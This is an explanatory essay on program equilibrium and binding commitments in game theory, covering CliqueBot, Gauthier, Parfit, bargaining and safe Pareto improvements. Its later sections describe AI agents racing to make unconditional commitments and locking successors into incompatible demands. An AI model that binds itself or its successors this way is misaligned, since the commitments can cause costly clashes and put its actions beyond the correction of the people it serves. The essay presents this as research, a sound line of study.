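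Having to randomise independently is a more serious limit, although it doesn't lower payoffs in the running Prisoner's Dilemma. If a player cooperates with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the player's average payoff is 3q − p, whether or not the two draws are linked. The link does affect payoffs in fight-or-relinquish, where independent draws give each player at most 3.125, while the commitment folk theorem allows 5.

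The gap arises because Tennenholtz has each player submit one program for certain, whereas Kalai and colleagues let players randomise over devices. They point out that the gap is surprising at first, because Tennenholtz's programs can output probabilities and their own devices output only definite actions. Programmers could also randomise over programs, in a language that lets one program read a number in another. Each would flip a coin to choose 1 or 2 and submit a common text with that number inserted. The two numbers would decide who fights, as the parents' sealed envelopes decided who insists, and each program would fight an opponent with any other text. Each player then averages 5. Another remedy is to give both programs the same random numbers, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) does in one version of its model.

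A program game also differs from the voluntary commitments of the earlier theorem because even a player who wants simply to cooperate or defect must submit a program that does so, and the opponent's program can read it. Under voluntary commitments, no player's device could detect which action an uncommitted player was about to take.

### Where the commitment lies

The players in a program game are the programmers, and each chooses only which program to submit. The rest is calculated by running the programs. CliqueBot doesn't use the payoffs, which appear nowhere in its text.

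This explains why two programmers can end up cooperating in a game where defection strictly dominates. As with the divorce lawyers, switching to defection also changes the opponent's action. In this case, that happens because the opponent's program reads the new text. To get 3, the programmer would have to change the action without changing the text, for instance by overriding the output after the comparison. The programmer is committed in the sense that they cannot do this.

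In Schelling's terms, CliqueBot contains both a promise to return a copy's cooperation and a warning that it will defect against everything else. The program for Chicken contains a real threat to insist even against an opponent that always insists. Tennenholtz presents program equilibrium as a way to give exact meaning to conditional statements such as "I will cooperate if you will cooperate".

Someone might object that two identical programs are one player, so no dilemma remains. Howard replies that the programs could compare only the subroutines they use for the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in everything else. Howard also notes that one could write two different programs that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves.

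### What the model supplies for free

The program game assumes that submission is final and simultaneous, that each program receives the other's exact code, that a shared device runs both programs, and that the players' actions follow the output. Without these assumptions, the CliqueBot equilibrium can fail.

If submission were not final, a programmer could let the opponent's CliqueBot read a matching text and then, before the computer runs that text, replace it with a program that always defects. The programmer would get 3 and the opponent −1. Both programmers could do this, so they would be back in the original dilemma. Revisions before the comparison are harmless as long as the opponent's program reads the final version.

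If submission is final but one programmer goes first and the other sees their program, they can still cooperate, since the best reply to CliqueBot is a copy. But the first programmer can do better by submitting a program that cooperates with probability 0.4 against one particular text, which always cooperates, and defects against any other. The second programmer gets 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 by submitting that text and at most 0 by submitting any other, so they submit it, and the first gets 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. The same pair of programs is not an equilibrium when both programmers submit at once, because the first could then get 3 by switching to a program that always defects.

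If the programs receive no code, each can only output a fixed action or a fixed lottery, and defecting is again the best choice whatever the opponent submits. False code is worse for an honest player. If a programmer can show the text of CliqueBot while running a program that defects, the opponent's CliqueBot cooperates and gets −1. The same result can happen by accident if one of two CliqueBots receives a text with a single wrong character, because it then defects while the other cooperates. LaVictoire and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the set-up.

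Economists have studied a similar problem with human agents. As Kalai and colleagues recount, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that hiring an agent whom the rival cannot observe doesn't really change a game's equilibrium. But Fershtman and Kalai found in 1997 that even unobserved delegation can change payoffs drastically, if one considers only equilibria that meet a stricter standard of rationality.

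In Tennenholtz's abstract, the programs run on a "shared computational devise". The device holds both files, compares them, and then runs those same files. If the programmers used private computers, each would need some other assurance that their opponent was running the file they had sent. The shared device also ensures that identical texts have identical effects. On a private machine, a programmer could leave CliqueBot's text untouched and change how the computer interprets the word "cooperate".

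Finally, somebody has to carry out the actions the programs select. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs may not have the authority to do so. A computer that controls the disks could open them itself. But if two arrested robbers submitted programs and both programs printed "stay silent", each robber could still gain 1 by confessing.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could model smart contracts, which are agreements written as programs, and AI agents whose code other agents can read. They also mention interactions between language models, in which the prompts people write serve as the programs.

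### Why exact matching is fragile

If one programmer adds a comment to CliqueBot or renames a variable, the new version follows the same rule, but its text no longer matches the original. The two programs then defect against each other, and both programmers get 0. Howard observed that a few extra spaces in one line, with the same change in the data, are enough to create a separate type. Such minute differences would split a population of these programs into groups that cooperate internally and defect against everyone else. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that even the pioneering versions by McAfee and Howard would have defected against each other, since one was a formula in recursion theory and the other was in BASIC.

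Two programmers who can talk beforehand can avoid this by agreeing on a text. Unlike the prisoners' agreement to stay silent, theirs is self-enforcing, because a programmer who expects the other to submit the agreed text does best by submitting it too. If two programmers who cannot talk each picked at random from ten equally natural versions of CliqueBot, they would match one time in ten and average 0.2 each.

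A programmer could instead list several acceptable texts. LaVictoire and colleagues object that the list must contain only programs that would cooperate in return, so programmers whose programs cooperate must still anticipate each other. Howard suggests comparing only the relevant subroutine, which allows differences elsewhere, but the subroutines must still match. Nakayama generalises Howard's program to recognise a class of similar programs, called kin. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a draft, uses a proof checker so that a program can cooperate with any sufficiently similar implementation of the same algorithm, whatever its coding style or comments.

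## Is a dilemma with commitments still the same dilemma?

Two programmers who both submit CliqueBot cooperate in a single play of a game with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some game theorists say this does not show that cooperating is rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the programmers are playing a different game. On their view, players of the original should still defect.

### Payoffs and independence

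This answer depends on what makes a game a Prisoner's Dilemma. The simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that each player prefer defecting alone to mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and mutual defection to cooperating alone. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) spells out a further condition, that each player's choice is logically and causally independent of the other's.

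The argument that defection dominates depends on both conditions. A player who compares a payoff of 3 for defecting with 2 for cooperating assumes that the other player will cooperate either way, which makes sense only if the first player's choice cannot affect the other's.

The payoffs must also include everything the players care about. Suppose a robber would feel so guilty about betraying a silent partner that going free is worth only 1.5 instead of 3. Staying silent is then the best reply to silence, while confessing is still the best reply to a confession. If both robbers feel this way, they are in a stag hunt, even though the prosecutor's offer hasn't changed. A robber who stays silent out of guilt is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that players should defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

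Some economists go further and treat payoffs as summaries of what a player would choose, an approach known as revealed preference. On this reading, writing 3 for lone defection and 2 for mutual cooperation just means that the player would defect if they knew the other was cooperating. This makes the case for defection very hard to refute, because a player who cooperates with that knowledge shows only that the payoffs were wrong. But neither prisoner knows what the other will do, so the argument also needs the principle that a player who would defect if they knew the other's choice, whatever it was, should also defect without knowing it. That principle is plausible when the other's action is independent of one's own, but it can fail when it isn't.

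A commitment that the other side can read removes this independence. If a programmer replaces CliqueBot with a program that defects, the opponent's CliqueBot defects too. Each pair of actions still has the same payoffs as in the base game, but the programmer can no longer change their own action without also changing the opponent's.

So the programmers' cooperation is no evidence against defecting in the base game, where players can't read each other's programs. Howard claims only that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a solution "in the new formulation", in which players know each other's algorithms instead of knowing each other to be rational. Howard does argue that this formulation is closer to a single play of the dilemma than the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs met repeatedly and could retaliate for earlier defections. Howard's programs need no memory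 of earlier encounters.

### Binmore's defence of defection

The economist Ken Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial and unworthy of its enormous literature. He begins with a question his mother used to ask when he misbehaved: "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" Immanuel Kant based a principle on a similar thought, that one should act only on a maxim that one could also will to be a universal law. Binmore answers that he is not everybody. It would be bad if everybody misbehaved, but one person's misbehaviour doesn't make others misbehave.

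A more sophisticated version of the mother's argument concerns an accomplice who thinks just as you do. Suppose the accomplice's choice matches yours with probability q. Your expected payoff is 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 if you cooperate and 3(1 − q) if you defect. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when q is above two-thirds, and with an exact replica you get 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The reply is that your choice doesn't cause your accomplice's choice, and whatever the accomplice does, you get 1 more by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an extended rebuttal of the replica argument in an earlier book by Binmore, and reports that both positions still have committed supporters.

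Program games don't depend on the outcome of this debate. CliqueBot reads the opponent's text and acts on it, so a programmer's choice of text causally affects what the opponent's program does. Someone who would defect against their own replica can consistently submit CliqueBot when they expect the other programmer to submit it. The programmers choose their programs independently, so the program game is a conventional non-cooperative game. Binmore, who came up with the idea for Howard's readable players, can therefore accept its equilibria without changing his view of the base game.

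Binmore does object to assuming that people are like this. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) calls the idea that humans can reliably signal how they are disposed to act, through involuntary facial expressions or otherwise, the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". Binmore attributes the idea to Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason* and David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, and adds that Charles Darwin had already considered and rejected it at length. The only argument Binmore repeats in the article is that any newspaper contains innumerable accounts of successful deceit.

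We should also expect deceit. If people cooperate with anyone who looks honest, a player does best by looking honest and defecting, which yields a payoff of 3. Howard's green-beard mutants exploited their neighbours in the same way. Newspaper reports show that people often fail to detect such impostors, although they don't show that people do no better than chance. This evidence doesn't apply when a shared computer gives the opponent a program's exact text. Transparency is an explicit rule of a program game, so the fallacy would be to apply the game's results to players who aren't subject to that rule.

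### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier hoped to show that rational people would keep their agreements without any device to bind them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the highest payoff at the time, so defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with other constrained maximisers, but defects against straightforward ones.

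If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximisers will cooperate and get 2 each. In every other pairing of the two types, both defect and get 0. Being a constrained maximiser is therefore never worse than being a straightforward one, and it is better whenever one meets another constrained maximiser. The flexible divorce lawyer had the same advantage over the tough one. Gauthier thought real people could only partly read each other's dispositions, which makes the argument harder.

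It is hard to state exactly what a constrained maximiser does. The rule is roughly to cooperate if the other player would cooperate in return, but when both players follow it, each one's choice depends on the other's, just as when each commits to matching the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher Peter Danielson avoided this circularity by writing programs that approximate the rule and cooperate with copies of themselves. Danielson favoured a less generous rule, reciprocal cooperation, which is to cooperate only if the other player would return cooperation and would also answer defection with defection. Against someone who always cooperates, a constrained maximiser cooperates and gets 2, while a reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 3.

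So far, Gauthier's argument is about which kind of agent to be, a choice that closely resembles choosing a program. Gauthier then argues that if it was rational to become a constrained maximiser, it is also rational to cooperate when the time comes, even though defecting would then raise the agent's payoff by 1. If this is right, people who can read one another can escape the dilemma just by being rational in Gauthier's sense, without lawyers, contracts or programs.

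### MacIntosh on acting from a disposition

MacIntosh argues that Gauthier cannot describe the constrained maximiser's cooperation as both voluntary and constrained. Gauthier wants it to be both. He writes of eliciting people's "voluntary compliance", but also of a person who "chooses, on utility maximizing grounds, not to make further choices on those grounds". MacIntosh considers two accounts of what the constrained maximiser's disposition could be.

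On one account, a disposition to cooperate is a mechanism, such as a hard-wired trait, a strong habit or a compulsion produced by hypnosis, that makes people cooperate with similar people whatever they prefer at the time. This would certainly constrain them, but they wouldn't be acting on their own preferences, so it is hard to call their cooperation voluntary. It isn't rational by Gauthier's own standard either, because he holds that rational choice maximises the satisfaction of present preferences. MacIntosh thinks it would be better to say that such people have rationally arranged to behave irrationally.

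On the other account, the disposition is a new preference for cooperating, for its own sake, with people who share that preference. With the payoffs used above, cooperating with such people becomes the dominant strategy if the new preference is worth more than 1. If it is worth 1.5, for example, cooperating brings 3.5 when the other person cooperates and 0.5 when they don't, compared with 3 and 0 for defecting. Cooperation is then voluntary but not constrained, because these people are doing what they most want. MacIntosh thinks this is the better account of what Gauthier should have meant.

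The two accounts closely match the two conditions that define the dilemma. If the disposition is a preference, the payoffs have changed. If it is a mechanism that others can see, a person's real choice is whether to install it, and other people's actions depend on that choice. In both cases, two constrained maximisers are not facing a Prisoner's Dilemma when they cooperate, so Binmore can accept their cooperation as easily as that of two CliqueBots.

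MacIntosh also considers whether Gauthier could say that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire. But a disposition may stop being useful after it is acquired. Suppose a constrained maximiser moves second, and the first player has already cooperated because they saw this disposition. If the second player can now drop it, the rational choice is to become a straightforward maximiser, and the same principle then makes it rational to defect. Gauthier therefore has to assume that the disposition is permanent. People would want it to be permanent when they acquire it, since otherwise it would reassure nobody. That explains why a person would agree to lose a freedom, but it doesn't make it rational to cooperate once the other player has moved.

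### Parfit's coconut

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacks the same step with a story about two people on a desert island. Both are transparent, so neither can hide their dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The intended victim can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and manages to do so. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both to pieces otherwise.

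The victim had good reason to become a threat-ignorer. If acting on a disposition is rational whenever acquiring it was rational, the victim should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if people still have reason to believe that acquiring it made their lives go better. The victim no longer has reason to believe this once the fatal threat arrives.

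Parfit then supposes that the victim would have died some time ago without the disposition. Acquiring it did make their life go better, so under the revised principle they should still keep the coconut. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed, so the victim would soon be free if they handed over the coconut. It now seems absurd for them to keep the coconut and die because the disposition was useful in the past.

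Gauthier could avoid this problem by requiring that the disposition be useful at the time of acting. But this would undermine the argument for keeping agreements, which the theory was meant to provide. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, because others will then deal with them. It may not help once it is time to keep the agreement, if they can break it quickly and secretly. In Hume's story, the farmer's trustworthiness is useful until the neighbour has helped with the harvest, after which it lowers the farmer's payoff by 1.

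Another of Parfit's examples concerns a robber who will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, knows what it does, and realises that threats are now pointless. Taking the drug was clearly rational. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Such acts come from a disposition that it was in his interests to have, so Gauthier's view implies that they are rational too. Parfit finds this hard to believe, and it seems more natural to say that the man had good reason to make himself irrational for a while.

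Gauthier also argued that people do better if they accept his theory of rationality than if they accept the standard one, which assesses each act by its expected benefit to the person who acts. Parfit answers with an objection from Shelly Kagan. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two are incompatible, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it recommends. Gauthier later argued for his view without starting from the standard theory, but Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true.

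Parfit grants that Gauthier's view has some appeal when applied to promises. Two constrained maximisers both gain from their dispositions, while nobody gains when the threat-ignorer keeps the coconut. So there may be some other reason to keep a mutually beneficial agreement. But Parfit's cases seem to refute the general principle that a good disposition makes the resulting acts rational.

The dispute matters less for players who have commitment devices. As Parfit points out, people should acquire the dispositions that are best for them under both Gauthier's theory and the standard theory, which differ only on whether the later acts are rational. Under both theories, a programmer who expects the other to submit CliqueBot should submit it too. CliqueBot cooperates without first evaluating whether cooperating is rational, and its programmer cannot intervene. The dispute matters a great deal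 for people without such a device, because they have to decide again when the time comes to act.

### McClennen's resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a way of keeping to plans that involves neither a mechanism nor a new preference. Suppose Hume's farmer foresees that they won't want to return their neighbour's help. They can accept that the neighbour will stay at home, and get 0, or pay 0.5 for a device that forces them to return the help, and get 1.5. McClennen's resolute chooser decides to return the help and then does so, because the plan as a whole is better than any they could otherwise have carried out, and gets the full 2.

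A commitment device makes defecting impossible or penalizes it enough to deter it. A resolute farmer can still stay at home on the second day and get 3, and only their own view of what is rational prevents this. Resolute choice is therefore a plan rather than a binding commitment in the sense used here. It is easier to set up than a device, but harder for the neighbour to check. The neighbour can read a contract, but to rely on the farmer's resolve they would have to know how the farmer will think tomorrow. The farmer must also answer MacIntosh's question of why a plan that has already secured the neighbour's help should still outweigh an extra payoff of 1.

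Resolute choice challenges Binmore more directly than program games do. A programmer who submits CliqueBot gets the highest payoff available given the other player's program, whereas a resolute farmer knowingly takes 2 even though the payoffs are unchanged and nothing prevents the farmer from taking 3. McClennen would still call the farmer rational.

### Different, but neither trivial nor uninteresting

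Critics in online discussions of program tournaments argue that seeing an opponent's source code is useless unless a trusted third party guarantees that the opponent will run it. A real Prisoner's Dilemma has no such third party, they say, so these tournaments are not Prisoner's Dilemmas. Defenders agree that the game is different, but reply that real agents have some information about each other and that a model with complete information is a natural first step towards understanding them. LaVictoire and colleagues similarly defend their own model as the limiting case of the partial information that real agents normally have.

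Commitment changes the game, but if anything it makes the game harder to analyze, not trivial as people sometimes conclude. The game that Binmore calls trivial has a single equilibrium. By Tennenholtz's theorem, the program game has many, including lopsided ones in which one programmer gets 2.6 and the other 0.2, so which program each should submit depends on what they expect from the other.

Even if the enlarged game were easy to play, it would still be interesting. In tax collection, for example, a taxpayer who expects to be caught cheating has an easy decision, but somebody had to design and pay for the audits that make it easy. Binmore notes that the US tax authority audits returns on the assumption that nearly everybody would learn to cheat without adequate disincentives. If it stopped, he argues, there would soon be too little money for the public goods everyone depends on. Audits,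 like courts and traffic police, work by changing the payoffs, whereas readable programs keep the payoffs the same and change what each player's action can depend on.

Binmore also explains human cooperation in terms of an enlarged game. Slightly more than half of laboratory subjects cooperate the first time they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore thinks they are following habits from everyday life, where people meet repeatedly and can punish those who let them down. When researchers tried a game about contributing to a common fund among the Orma, an East African people, their local assistants immediately recognised it as "harambee", the custom of collecting money from villagers for projects such as a school. Harambee includes penalties for free riders, which the experiment lacked. Binmore reports that in Western experiments where people play such games repeatedly with new partners, about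 90 percent end up contributing nothing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Binmore and the economist Robert Sugden deny that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a good model of the problem of cooperation. If rational players are bound to defect, the problem has no solution. The stag hunt may be a better model, because cooperation there is difficult but possible. This is a reason to study enlarged games, since adding commitments is one way to turn a game where rational players cannot cooperate into one where cooperation is an equilibrium.

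This question is practical for designers of systems in which many AI agents interact, because they can choose what to add to the base game. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* sets out a research agenda for finding which additions make cooperation rational for such agents. The agenda begins with CoopEval, a 2026 framework for comparing mechanisms on the same social dilemmas.

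## What stays hard when every commitment is binding and visible?

Suppose nobody can escape a commitment and each program receives the other's true code. The folk theorem then implies that every two-player game has an efficient equilibrium. The players still have to reach it, and stronger commitments or clearer code won't always help.

### Good and bad equilibria

In the program game built on the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of CliqueBot form an equilibrium, and so do two programs that always defect. The second equilibrium is fragile because both programmers prefer the payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation to the 0 from mutual defection. Switching from an always-defecting program to CliqueBot also doesn't lower a programmer's payoff, unless the opponent has submitted an unusual program that rewards defectors.

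Programs that reason about each other can also have several consistent outcomes. The essay *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* compares two such programs. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. RaifBot defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, while two RaifBots defect, even though RaifBot sounds more generous because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. In both pairs, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would each be self-fulfilling, and the programs reach the one they try to prove. The programmer therefore has to specify which self-fulfilling outcome to prefer.

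This only qualifies the claim that commitments make the Prisoner's Dilemma easy. The programmers face something like a stag hunt, in which they agree on the best outcome and miss it only if they expect the wrong thing from each other.

### Bargaining over the gains

The players may also disagree about which efficient outcome is best. On a graph with the first player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the second player's on the vertical axis, the four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma are the corners of a quadrilateral, and lotteries over them fill in the rest. Each player can guarantee at least 0 by defecting, so we can remove every point that gives either player less, which leaves a kite with corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). By the commitment folk theorem, every point in the kite is the result of some equilibrium. The efficient points lie on the two outer edges, which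 meet at (2, 2). As we move along either edge away from (2, 2), one player gains 1 for every 3 that the other loses.

A programmer who submits first can impose a lopsided lottery worth 2.6 to the first player and 0.2 to the second. Suppose the first player demands that lottery here. The second player would do better to accept than to get 0, but can also make the mirror-image demand. If each submits a program that carries out its own lottery when the other agrees and defects otherwise, the two demands add up to 5.2, but no outcome pays more than 4 in total, so both programs defect and both players get 0.

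This is not an equilibrium, since either player could have had 0.2 by giving in, but each may have acted sensibly given what they believed. If the only options are the two lopsided lotteries, insisting on one's own is better whenever the other player gives in with probability above 1/14. In the mixed equilibrium, each player insists 13 times out of 14 and averages about 0.19. The equal split helps if both players consider it. A player who would otherwise propose (2, 2) should demand 2.6 only if the other is at least 77% as likely to give in as to propose the equal split too. The equal split is an obvious compromise when payoffs are symmetric, but many games have no obvious compromise.

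More sophisticated conditions don't necessarily prevent the collision. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two people whose AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get 0. The second person might submit a program that accepts the first slot if the other program always insists on it, and otherwise insists on the second. This program gets the second slot against flexible opponents and avoids a clash with stubborn ones. But if the first person expects it, their best reply is a program that always insists on the first slot. If the second person reasons in the same way, both submit stubborn programs and the meeting never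 happens, even though each program is binding and can read the other perfectly.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, trace the difficulty to what would happen without an agreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nearly everyone expects mutual defection, so mutual cooperation is clearly an improvement for both. In Chicken, a coin flip to decide who yields would give each driver 2 on average, but a driver who expects the other to yield anyway expects 3 and will reject the coin flip. If both drivers expect 3, no agreement can satisfy them both, because they expect 6 between them and their payoffs can total at most 4. Even a driver who doesn't expect the other to yield has a reason to pretend otherwise.

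Bargaining is therefore a counterexample to the claim that binding commitments make dilemmas trivial, at least in games where the players rank the efficient outcomes differently. Commitments let the players enforce any deal they agree on, but if each commits to a different deal, they can end up at (0, 0).

### Commitment races

In Chicken, the first driver to commit to insisting gets 3 and the other gets 1, but if both commit before either can see the other's commitment, they crash and get 0. Suppose this happens in a fraction t of encounters, and that otherwise each driver is equally likely to be first. They then average 2(1 − t) each. Drivers who cannot commit average 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium, so being able to commit makes both drivers worse off if t is more than a quarter.

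Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this is a general danger for consequentialists, which Kokotajlo defines as agents who don't care whether their current options result from someone's past malicious behaviour. Such an agent yields to a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel, however unfair the manoeuvre was. Anyone who expects to deal with consequentialists therefore wants to commit as soon as possible, but Kokotajlo warns that committing too soon can be disastrous. Kokotajlo is particularly concerned with advanced AI systems that can modify themselves.

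A player who predicts that the other will commit has the same reason to yield as one who sees the commitment, so either can lose such a race. It can therefore be an advantage to commit before thinking about the other player at all, but that is also when a player is most likely to choose a bad commitment.

In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before discovering that their demands are incompatible. An AI could instead promise to drop its demand if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one. But the other AI could exploit this promise by demanding a lot, so each may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

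Any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous may also be intelligent enough to stay out of such races. This isn't obvious, though, because an AI could get caught in one before it had learned to reason about them well.

A player can also adopt a policy that makes aggressive commitments unprofitable. In the bargaining example above, a player could accept the demand for 2.6 with probability 0.75 and otherwise defect. The demand would then bring 1.95 on average, slightly less than the 2 available from an equal split. These refusals would lower the player's own payoff by only 0.05 on average. But the opponent has to see the policy before making a demand, and it works smoothly only if both players have the same idea of a fair deal. If one thinks (2, 2) is fair and the other thinks (2.3, 1.1) is, each will sometimes punish the other for an offer that the other considers reasonable.

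The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI (artificial superintelligence) can easily solve* originally relied on a simpler defence, in which each side avoids simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the solution might work in a more limited way, by preventing a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into a disaster.

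Commitment races are strong evidence that binding commitments don't make dilemmas trivial, since the commitments themselves cause the losses. However, these losses depend on a delay between when an agent commits and when others see it. If everyone saw each commitment the instant it took effect, the driver who committed second in a game of Chicken would always yield in time, and the result would be unequal but efficient.

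### Safe Pareto improvements

If players can't agree on how to divide the gains, they may still make their disagreements less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country has a commission that decides whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a devastating war. But neither dares to leave its army at home, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one, with payoffs of 5 for the invader and −5 for the country invaded.

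The countries could tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to act as if a clash of unarmed demands were as bad as a war. The table shows the payoffs, with the first country's listed first.

| Who demands the desert | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs without armies | Payoffs the commissions must pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
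| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as they would with armies, so they should make the same demands. When the countries would have gone to war, they now get 1 each instead of −3, and nothing else changes. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war would break out one time in sixteen. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities, because the instructions can't make either of them worse off however the commissions play. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement.

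The argument assumes that the commissions never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. It also assumes that they play two games in corresponding ways if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names can matter in practice, since people often coordinate on whichever option stands out. The commissions must also be unable to make further commitments.

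The countries need conditional commitments. If one left its army at home unconditionally, the other would do better to send its own, so each must make its instructions depend on the other giving matching ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can arise in a program equilibrium if the programs can delegate decisions to the representatives and the original way of playing gives each player at least their minmax value.

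An outside investor can help when the players have no representatives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players commit to act on the result of a symbolic version of the game, then play that version before the real one. In the version of Chicken used here, each driver would write "insist" or "yield" on a piece of paper. If only one writes "insist", they do as they wrote. If both write "insist", they both yield in the real game and give their combined payoff of 4 to an investor, so each ends up with 0, as in a crash. An investor who expects the mixed equilibrium, in which both insist a quarter of the time, would pay up to 1 in advance for the right to that payoff. If the drivers split that payment, their average rises from 1.5 to 2 each, the most both can get at once.

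For this to work, the players must be able to transfer payoffs as if they were money. They must not make any other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The investor must have no influence on how the players play, and the players must not learn the price until afterwards.

The same idea helps a third party choosing a game for other people. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them $5 each. Which is better depends on how they would play Chicken. But for some pairs of games, one is better for both players however they would resolve such uncertainty. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relaxes the visibility requirement and studies safe Pareto improvements from commitments that others can verify only afterwards.

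### Agreeing on an improvement

Players may disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine another possible set of instructions, under which the first country peacefully takes the desert whenever both countries demand it. The first country would prefer these instructions, but the second would prefer the original ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe improvement on randomly generated games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between players made safe improvements more common but tended to make bargaining over the improvements harder.

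DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which programs renegotiate. Each program contains a default program and a set of outcomes that it would accept instead. If both programs can renegotiate, they first work out what their defaults would do. If the result is inefficient and both sets contain the same improvement, they play it. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the scheduling example, two stubborn programs that would otherwise miss each other could both accept the third slot, so each person would get 1 instead of 0.

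Under certain assumptions, players never do worse in expectation by making their programs flexible enough to guarantee each of them at least their worst payoff in any efficient outcome. This minimum is 1 in both the scheduling example and Chicken, so drivers who would otherwise have crashed do at least as well as if they had yielded. But the guarantee doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, because a lone cooperator gets −1 in an efficient outcome. Even if we exclude outcomes below a player's floor, the worst efficient payoff is 0, which two players who demand 2.6 each and end up at (0, 0) already get. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players may have no incentive to go beyond the guaranteed minimum.

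The result requires each player to be confident that opponents won't punish a willingness to renegotiate by bargaining harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several reasons for caution. The programs must be able to verify exactly how their opponents would have responded to other programs. The proof assumes that everyone commits simultaneously, although unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument may not need this assumption. The published algorithm offers its fallback to anyone who uses the same renegotiation procedure, which could encourage aggressive demands. A player who knows that disagreement will do little harm may also demand more from the start, just as insured people may take greater risks.

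Safe Pareto improvements therefore weaken the objection from bargaining but don't answer it. They can prevent much of the harm from failing to agree, especially in games where failure means a war or a crash, but they don't determine how the players should divide the resulting gains.

### Private facts

DiGiovanni and colleagues mention that two sides could also avoid a war over territory by holding a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would. They would have to agree on the odds, but each may know things about its own army that the other doesn't. Reading the other side's strategy is not enough to learn these things, because a strategy specifies what a player would do in each situation but not which situation the player is in.

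DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with a country that may be strong or weak. A rival offers it a share of a territory, and if the country refuses, they fight. Suppose the country would win with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and each side would lose 0.1 of the territory's value by fighting. A strong country expects 0.7 from a war, so it refuses anything less, while a weak one accepts 0.3. If the rival thinks there is a one-third chance that the country is strong, offering 0.3 brings the rival 0.5 on average, and offering 0.7 brings only 0.3. So the rival offers 0.3, and a strong country goes to war. The country could publish its whole decision rule and bind itself to follow it, but the rival still wouldn't know whether the country was strong.

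A strong country could prove its strength to avoid a war, but doing so can also expose a weakness. When players can disclose facts in a way that others can verify, those with good news often do so, and everyone else's silence then gives them away, which economists call unraveling. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, however, the country also has a weak point at one of two sites, and inspectors who assess its army would learn which. The rival would attack the weak point only if it knew where it was. After an inspection, it would offer a strong country 0.7, just enough to prevent a war, and then attack the weak point. A strong country therefore does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

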